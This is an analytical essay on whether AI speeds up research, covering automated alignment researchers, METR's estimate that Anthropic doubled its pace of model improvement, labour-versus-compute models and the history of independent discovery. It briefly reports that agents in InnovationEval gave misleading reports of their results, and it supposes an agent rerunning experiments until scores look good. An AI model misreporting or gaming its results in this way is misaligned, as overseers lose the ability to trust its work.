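AI systems have matched or beaten human researchers when a benchmark could measure which ideas worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method.

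The best methods the AI agents produced outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. On problems like these, AI systems can apparently both propose ideas and choose among them.

However, the human researchers had at most eight hours each, and the comparison uses the best of the AI methods. Chen and colleagues also chose these problems because they had public benchmarks, which many questions in AI safety lack.

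An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar result and a similar limitation. Agents looked for ways in which a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

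### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Some of the best evidence that AI can produce important new ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades.

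Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Khanna, Putterman and Song credited the main ideas behind the result to GPT-6.2 Astra, working with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

The same model scored below chance on TASTE. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar contrast in everyday use, where Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. A model can succeed in mathematics despite poor judgement partly because it can try many approaches and discard those whose proofs fail.

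When experiments are expensive, researchers can afford to test fewer bad ideas. If a share p of ideas work and each costs c to test, finding one that works costs c/p on average, or 1,000c if one idea in a thousand works.

| | Cheap check | Costly experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing one idea | $1 | $7,500 |
| Cost of finding one that works | $1,000 | $7.5 million |
| The same, if better choices make one in a hundred work | $100 | $750,000 |

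The $7,500 is roughly the cost of 3,000 hours of chip time at $2.50 an hour, and 3,000 hours is the budget for each agent in InnovationEval. A tenfold improvement in choosing ideas saves $900 per successful idea in one case and $6.75 million in the other.

Experiments can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work. If its test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't, the laboratory ends up with 8 real successes and about 50 false ones. It then has to spend more compute repeating experiments to tell them apart, which a correct proof doesn't require. An agent that repeats runs until the score looks good would add to the false successes.

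Some AI research is more like mathematics, in that a laboratory can quickly check whether a change makes code run faster or helps a small model. AI systems may soon produce many improvements of this kind. They seem less likely to succeed at finding improvements that help only in large training runs, because each test is expensive.

AI systems might avoid the need to run some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score won't change and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. But these experiments were small, and models that predict them well may not do as well on large ones.

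### Whether many ideas are different ideas

Generating many research ideas adds little if most of them repeat one another. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five AI models and several prompting methods to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between ideas. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same research areas.

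The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers the models had started from. Their average distance from those papers was 21% less than that of human papers that later cited the same work, even though the prompts asked for novelty. Combining different models did not help much, because their ideas overlapped too.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the other four models, which were all fairly small. This result doesn't suggest that better models would produce a wider range, though they might. The AI ideas covered a narrower range than human papers in every field except mathematics.

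Kanke found repetition among newer models as well. Kanke also asked each model to list obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, all four larger models began with the same experiment, both as single agents and as teams.

But the models varied. About 60% of the experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewers did not find obvious, compared with 10% of those from Fable 5.1. Repetition may therefore depend on how developers train and prompt a model.

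Running many automated researchers at once would help less if they duplicated each other's work. Davidson and Houlden's 2.8-fold speed-up from 30 times as many researchers already allows for some duplication, since it is 30 to the power of 0.3. If copies of an AI model duplicated more work and the exponent fell to 0.15, the speed-up would be only 1.7-fold.

#### A narrower field

Human researchers have also been converging on the same topics. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unevenly their main keywords were distributed, on a scale where 0 means that every keyword is equally common. The figure had been steady at about 0.26 for decades. After the Transformer appeared in 2017, it rose to 0.33 within eight years. More than half of the researchers'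 moves between subfields were into AI.

Lu and colleagues also measured new ideas by counting new nouns in the papers' summaries. Each breakthrough brought a burst of new nouns and then a decline, which was steeper after the Transformer than after AlexNet. They argue that a successful approach draws people away from the alternatives that the next breakthrough would need. This fits Sutskever's complaint that there are now more companies than ideas.

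Nouns are a crude measure because researchers can describe a new method in old words. A field may also concentrate on one approach because it works. Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about language models. The narrowing began years before AI systems could write research proposals, so those systems did not start it.

AI systems could still make it worse by learning from a literature that has become less varied. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* reports that AI adoption is associated with a narrower range of knowledge in science. This may be partly because AI users choose topics with plenty of data, where AI tools are easiest to apply.

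### Checking becomes scarce

As papers become easier to write, the people who check them have more to do. From 1 October 2026, arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, according to its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

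STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Despite these rules, the public list of submissions showed 1,665 papers in November, about twice as many as recent editions received.

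More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that AI has probably sped up discovery in mathematics, but that the value of the extra work is hard to measure. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) points out that AI can make it harder to direct reviewers to the best papers, because the features editors use to screen papers initially may become less informative about quality. Reviewers were already less confident before the latest increase in papers. Lu and colleagues found that their average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025.

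AI companies can use an idea without a journal's approval, but they face a similar shortage. Anthropic reports that staff working with its models now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. AI reviewers could help, but in InnovationEval people had to check every result because the agents' own reports were misleading.

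## What measured acceleration inside AI companies shows

AI systems are still unreliable at choosing research directions, but a company that uses them heavily might progress faster anyway. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was the main reason. This speedup would be strong evidence that more labour alone can accelerate research if Anthropic's experiments used no more compute than expected, but little evidence either way if they used much more.

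### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague checked that person's work.

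The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts many benchmark results on one scale. Steady progress appears as a straight line on this index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR estimated a factor of about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top of many of the benchmarks.

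METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own. This fits the poor results on InnovationEval, though researchers at Anthropic did see "signs of life".

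Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

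Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But these estimates come from the same company's data, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between independent estimates would.

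### Other readings of the same scores

The scores might also show a single jump followed by a milder acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a step at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. After the step, the line rises 1.63 times as steeply as before, or 1.69 times if the change in slope starts ten weeks later. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled.

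A jump alone would not explain the scores, because they kept rising faster afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have thought there was just a jump. Including the unreleased models rules that out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. But hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up too, because the old trend already included steady growth in staff.

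### Why doubling progress takes more than twice the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out in three steps how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

1. Software is only one source of progress. If it normally supplies two-thirds of the growth in effective compute and training compute keeps to its trend, software must improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If it supplies half, it must improve 3 times as fast.
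2. Labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and experiment compute keeps to its trend, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the speed-up by using a range of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months the required uplift is perhaps 10.

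A labour uplift of 10 is much more than having ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. A company could probably never achieve that by hiring, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

Ryan Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which uses the formula

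speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If experiment compute stays on trend, improving software 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times the labour (2.5^(1/0.55)). Greenblatt leaves out step 3, so this is the labour uplift needed when an acceleration begins.

The standard model of idea production gives an estimate for step 3. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is then about 2.3 times as high as it would have been, and the next improvement is harder to find. Greenblatt's exponents add up to 1, so k is 1. If k/b is 2.4, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the labour needed to hold the pace has risen from 5.3 times to about 10 times, the same as Cotra's figure. If k/b is 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues quote for OpenAI, it has risen to about 26 times. That is higher than anyone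 at Anthropic reports, so either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this value of k/b implies, or something besides AI labour has helped.

### Estimates of the uplift itself

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff say informally, which is about 12. Most other estimates are much lower.

#### What eight times the code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model gives a research uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

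This result hardly depends on whether code can replace other research work. If the two are strong complements, researchers will have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield 8 times the code. That leaves researchers much more time for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers will be spending nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have made each hour of it about 4 times as productive, and the uplift is 3.1.

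The larger problem is that a line of code written by AI may be worth less than one a person would have written by hand:

- AI code can be longer for the same function. In an early-2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, output has really risen 4.4-fold.
- Some of the code would never have been worth writing by hand. People at METR have had AI build a diagram of everything a project depends on, or redo a project's statistics for the sake of one check. Kwa thinks AI might speed up such work more than 20-fold, though it may be only 5 to 20% as valuable as ordinary code.
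- Researchers may write more code than is useful because it has become fun. In the same trial, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and also correcting for length lowers it to about 2. But if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise to 3.2. Kwa's central figure is 2.5.

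AI coding can't account for much of the change in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By the same square-root rule, the uplift in late 2025 was only about 1.6, which makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast in Greenblatt's formula. METR also thought other factors mattered then.

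#### Surveys and trials

In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median reported speedup was 3 times. Some of the work people do faster may not be worth doing, so the gain in value is closer to what matters for research.

METR has some doubts about the size of these answers. METR (2026) had also criticised an Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A randomised trial would be better, but METR (2026) found in February that many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so a trial without them understates the benefit. Some who took part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how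 long each task took.

The next table applies Greenblatt's formula to each estimate, on the assumptions that software accounts for two-thirds of progress, that all compute stays on trend, and that ideas have not yet become harder to find.

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast |
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
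| Kwa's estimate from code, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 times |
| Cotra's inference, November 2026 | about 10 | 2.7 times |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | about 12 | 2.9 times |

Cotra's uplift gives more than a doubling here only because the table leaves out the third step of the argument. The estimates also differ partly because the models improved during the year and partly because they measure different things. Greenblatt distinguishes making everyone work faster from adding people, speeding up the tasks people happen to be doing, or having AI do a share of the work. Having AI do 90% of the work could be far less useful than making everyone ten times as fast.

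According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That corresponds to an uplift of about 1.55, so METR's figure of 1.9 was surprisingly high under this model. Either the uplift has grown very quickly since the spring, or something besides labour also contributed to the speed-up.

### How much of the acceleration came from compute

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that labour was not the only cause of the acceleration. He uses "R&D compute" to mean experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it has not publicly ruled out faster growth in experiment compute.

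Tadepalli reasons that more productive researchers have more tests worth running, which makes each experiment chip more valuable. If chip prices stay the same and AI makes researchers K times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that the company should also use K times as much experiment compute. Software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 from labour times K^0.45 from compute, which equals K. In logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for compute, with the remaining 20% still due to other causes.

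Extra experiment compute also reduces the uplift that researchers need. Improving software 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays on trend, but 3.0 times if it doubles relative to trend. Greenblatt also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the one-third used in earlier calculations is within that range.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed, compute on trend | Labour needed, compute doubled |
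|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 3.1 times |
| one-third | 16 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 4.2 times |

The answers for doubled compute are close together and not far above Kwa's estimate from code, but those for compute on trend range from plausible to hard to believe.

Some of what Anthropic's researchers told METR supports Tadepalli. One said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked, and another said they were now limited only by ideas and compute, not by code. Testing ten ideas instead of one usually takes more compute, unless the tests are smaller.

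However, Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from what a sensible company would have done rather than observing it. He acknowledges that extra chips may cost more, because a company must buy them in a hurry or take them from training or from customers. By his calculation, labour's part of the split rises from 55% to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Even then, AI labour would account for only 64% of the whole acceleration, because the split covers just METR's 80%. Labour's part would also be larger if the company were slow to move its chips, but he finds it hard to believe that a leading company would take more than a year to do so.

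Anthropic may have had few chips to move to experiments. Its compute spending is still roughly on its trend since 2023, judging by figures in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. If total compute was on trend too, experiments could get twice their trend amount only by taking twice their usual share. If Anthropic divided its compute as OpenAI has, experiments and other research would already use about 45% of it, and doubling that share would leave almost nothing for customers. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, so it can't have stopped serving them.

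The increase may therefore have been smaller than Tadepalli's argument implies, unless Anthropic devoted a much smaller share of its compute to experiments at the start or its total compute grew faster this year than the average suggests. The exact size matters for his headline claim because, in a 2.5-fold speed-up, AI labour's share of the whole acceleration falls below half only if experiment compute rose to more than about 2.1 times its trend. At twice the trend, AI labour still accounts for 53%.

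The two sides may also differ in whether they credit AI with the gains from extra compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR could have done so, on the grounds that the compute was worth adding only because AI had made researchers more productive. That is a reasonable way to explain past progress, but a poor way to predict progress with fewer chips. Suppose labour rose threefold and experiment compute doubled relative to trend. Together they would double the pace of overall progress, while the labour alone would make it 1.55 times as fast and the compute alone 1.24 times. The 1.55 figure is the relevant one for estimating what automated researchers could do without additional compute.

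### A straight line at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides evidence against METR's assessment. Google DeepMind's capability index rose at a nearly constant rate, even though the company uses AI heavily for coding. If writing code had been the main constraint on research, the index should have started rising faster.

The trend could still have turned upwards too little to notice. Under Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2 makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the choice of analysis can change such a slope. A straight line is also compatible with a large contribution from AI, because progress might otherwise have slowed if ideas were getting harder to find or other inputs were growing more slowly.

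The contrast between Google and Anthropic is weak evidence about AI labour in general. Anthropic may use AI better, or may have moved more compute to experiments. The companies also use different indexes and different models, so even the shapes of their trend lines are hard to compare. But Google's result is a good reason not to assume that every company with a lot of AI-written code is progressing twice as fast.

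### Which input is limiting

Neither software's share of progress nor the way credit for past acceleration is divided shows which constraint is binding. In Greenblatt's formula, the binding constraint depends on the weights, which are assumptions that METR's public figures don't test.

If outsiders knew how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, they could use the figures to test whether labour can replace compute. The table uses Greenblatt's weights to show how much labour is needed to improve software 2.5 times as fast under three elasticities of substitution.

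| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed, compute on trend | Labour needed, compute doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | impossible | 3.1 times |
| 1 | 5.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.2 times | 3.0 times |

If experiment compute stayed on trend, the elasticity can't be 0.5, because at that elasticity even unlimited labour could speed up software progress only 2.2-fold. Sceptics who expect a hard ceiling would have to expect a higher one. If experiment compute doubled, all three elasticities require almost the same labour, so we can't tell from the acceleration which is right.

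The test is even weaker because the acceleration itself is uncertain. The next table uses an elasticity of 1, takes several of METR's figures at face value, and assumes that AI labour and experiment compute explain all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour needed, compute on trend | Labour needed, compute doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
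| 1.5 times | 1.75 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 times | 4.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.8 times | 3.7 times | 11 times | 6.1 times |

Kwa's uplift of 2.5 would be enough to explain an acceleration of 1.4 without any extra compute. It would explain an acceleration of 1.9 only if experiment compute had also risen to about 2.2 times its trend. An elasticity of 0.5 is also possible with an acceleration of 1.4, if labour was 3.1 times as large and compute stayed on trend.

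Most plausibly, AI labour has made Anthropic's research appreciably faster, by more than the surveys of early 2026 suggested, and extra experiments contributed an unknown amount. This evidence improves on the earlier estimates of substitution because it comes from a period when labour was becoming cheap relative to compute, but it is narrower, covering one company for one year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI and how they allocate compute, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. If companies repeated these reports every quarter and listed experiments separately from final training runs, the reports could show whether experiment compute rose before progress did. Outside checks would make the reports more useful. During METR's visit, Anthropic dropped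 a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, though it now plans to give evaluators from several organisations regular access to internal data.

Even complete figures for the past year would describe a period when chips were abundant. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli explains this by saying that Anthropic can give its experiments more compute, which is much easier when total compute is quadrupling every year. Suppose compute growth slowed until experiments had half the compute that the old trend implied. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 1, keeping software progress at 2.5 times its old speed would take about 9 times the labour. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited labour could make software progress only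 11% faster than its old speed.

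## How to judge whether a research contribution is replaceable

Whichever input limits AI progress, the effect of a research contribution depends on what would have happened without it. The sooner the same result would have come anyway, the more replaceable the contribution is. A tenfold efficiency gain that a rival was a month away from changes little, and can matter less than a small gain from an idea nobody else would have tried for ten years. Judging replaceability therefore means estimating the contribution's advance, which is how much earlier the result arrived because of it.

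A research contribution is replaceable if another group could find the same idea, or if developers could reach the same capability by a different route, such as training with more compute.

### When someone else would find the idea

Suppose four groups could find an idea, each at a rate of 0.25 a year, or roughly a 2% chance every month. Their rates add up to 1 a year, and

expected advance = 1 / combined rate

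so a fifth group that publishes the idea today brings it forward by a year on average. The average hides a wide spread. Half the time, one of the four would have found the idea within about eight months, but there is a 14% chance that none of them would have found it within two years, and a 5% chance that none would have within three.

This calculation assumes that the rates stay constant and that the groups succeed or fail independently. The second assumption is weaker, because groups that read the same papers and hire from the same places tend to overlook the same things. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be easy for all four groups, with a combined rate of 1.8 a year, or hard for all of them, with a combined rate of 0.2. The average rate is still 1, but the expected advance is now 2.8 years, because the hard cases take five years on average. AI models' ideas also overlap, so a thousand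 automated researchers shouldn't count as a thousand independent groups.

A company that finds an idea and keeps it secret has replaced the contribution only for its own models. For the whole field, the rate should include only groups that would publish the idea or let it leak.

### When more compute would do the same job

If an idea makes training more efficient, developers without it can reach the same capability by waiting until they can afford a larger run. The wait is

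advance = ln(efficiency gain) / ln(yearly growth of compute)

When compute grows fivefold a year, an idea that triples compute efficiency is equivalent to ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years of compute growth, or about eight months. Developers who never get the idea reach every later level of capability about eight months late.

Other software improvements would also help make up for a missing idea. If they triple efficiency each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls to about five months. The table applies both calculations to savings mentioned earlier, as if each idea were missing today.

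| Idea | Compute saved | Delay, compute growth only | Delay, compute and other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings | 1.7 times | 4 months | 2 months |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7 to 11 times | 15 to 18 months | 9 to 11 months |
| Transformer | 20 to 50 times | 22 to 29 months | 13 to 17 months |

The formula treats the saving as fixed, so its result is too low for improvements whose saving grows with scale. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the Transformer's advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. An LSTM run must therefore grow tenfold to match a fivefold increase in a Transformer run. If compute grows fivefold a year, the tenfold increase takes 1.4 years, so a developer still using LSTMs would fall about five months further behind every year.

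The formula doesn't work for some contributions, so only the first measure applies to them. If Sutskever is right that scaling will leave something important missing, no amount of extra compute would replace the idea that supplies it. A larger training run also can't replace a test that shows whether a model is deceiving its users.

When both kinds of replacement are possible, the one that comes first sets the advance. If compute growth would make up for the idea after T years,

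expected advance = (1 − e^(−rate × T)) / rate

If the combined rate is 1 a year and T is eight months, the result is about six months. Slower compute growth would raise T, and automated researchers might raise the rate.

### How often researchers duplicate one another

The hard part is estimating the rate, which sociologists have argued about for a century. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas drew the list from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, covering 1420 to 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable given railways and electric motors. Critics objected that the list was vague about what counted as the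 same invention.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, which other scientists later made independently.

Lists of examples prove that duplication happens, but measuring how common it is also requires counting the discoveries that nobody duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several attempts to do this.

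| Field and period | What researchers counted | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Scientists already beaten to their current result | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | Lasting new technical terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6%, perhaps 2 to 3% after removing repeats by the same author |
| US patents, 1998 to 2014 | Official disputes over who invented something first | 0.02% |

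Michaël Bikard uses citations instead. If later papers keep citing the same two articles side by side in the same brackets, the two probably report the same discovery. Searching a medical database of 29.3 million papers this way turned up 10,927 pairs. That is well under 0.1% of papers, but the method can find a pair only if both articles have enough citations and the full text of several citing papers is available. It therefore works better for studying such pairs than for counting them.

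The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Before publication, they must deposit each structure in a shared database, where it stays hidden from competitors for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore see when two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races, involving 5% of 67,297 projects. Without the winner, the structure would have come out a few months later at most, because the other team had already finished it.

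Clancy uses the duplication rates to estimate how much later a discovery would come if the person who made it had not. If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67%. In the terms used above, the expected advance is about 33 to 50 years.

That seems too long for structural biology. Hill and Stein estimate a 3% chance of being scooped, but only between submission and publication. If that takes two to six months, the yearly chance is between 6 and 17%, and the expected advance falls to between 5 and 16 years. Even this range may be wrong, because rivals often start on a protein at the same time, when a new technique first makes it solvable, and the chance of being scooped could fall once they have moved on.

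Averages also hide large differences between projects. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone else makes an important discovery, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is only 12%.

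Clancy concludes that the main discoveries of science don't depend on any one researcher, while the smaller ones that branch off from them depend much more on chance. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Great ideas are therefore not always the hardest to replace. Many companies will pursue an obviously valuable improvement in training efficiency, so a researcher may have more lasting influence with a result that looked unpromising to everyone else.

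### What the counts leave out

A list of inventions that two or more people made independently, like Ogburn and Thomas's, leaves out any idea that only one person had. It therefore includes only replaceable inventions, however many irreplaceable ones there were.

But the lack of a duplicate doesn't prove that an idea was irreplaceable either. Publication usually stops other people from looking for the same thing, and Hill and Stein note that scientists often abandon projects after a rival publishes. Suppose others would find an idea at a combined rate of one a year, and its discoverer publishes after three months. There is a 78% chance that nobody else finds it before publication, so it would usually look unique even though others would have found it in another year on average.

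Merton argued that scientists hurry to publish because they expect others to get there soon, so a discovery with one discoverer is often one that others would have made too if the first publication hadn't stopped them. As Brooke paraphrases the argument, if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. This is a fair point about many discoveries, but it makes the general claim that discoveries are replaceable almost impossible to disprove, because both duplicates and their absence count as evidence for it. Scientists' own fears of being scooped are also a poor guide. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, nine times the real figure.

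A better test is to keep two groups of researchers apart and see whether they find the same things. Politics has separated researchers this way a few times. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended, so they weren't simply duplicating each other's work.

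Soviet and American mathematics also developed partly in isolation. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. Still, it is unclear whether the sudden exchange of ideas made mathematics much better overall. Each side may have found the most important results independently or already learned of them from the other.

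This evidence suggests that secrecy between AI companies could make their research less alike and each company's ideas harder for the others to replace. But AI companies are much less isolated, because staff change employers and anyone can query a rival's model to see what it can do.

### Two reasoning models in one month

In January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both reported that they had trained reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, with large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning. Simple rules rewarded it for correct answers and the right format (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final model DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more stages of training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

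If DeepSeek had published nothing, other developers would still have had a public account of this general approach within weeks. The approach was therefore highly replaceable, though some parts of the recipe may not have been. A rival's report also would not have replaced the R1 model itself, which DeepSeek released for others to download and distil.

Both companies were following OpenAI's o1, however, so their near-tie is very weak evidence of how long the field would have waited without it.

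### The disputed enzyme discovery

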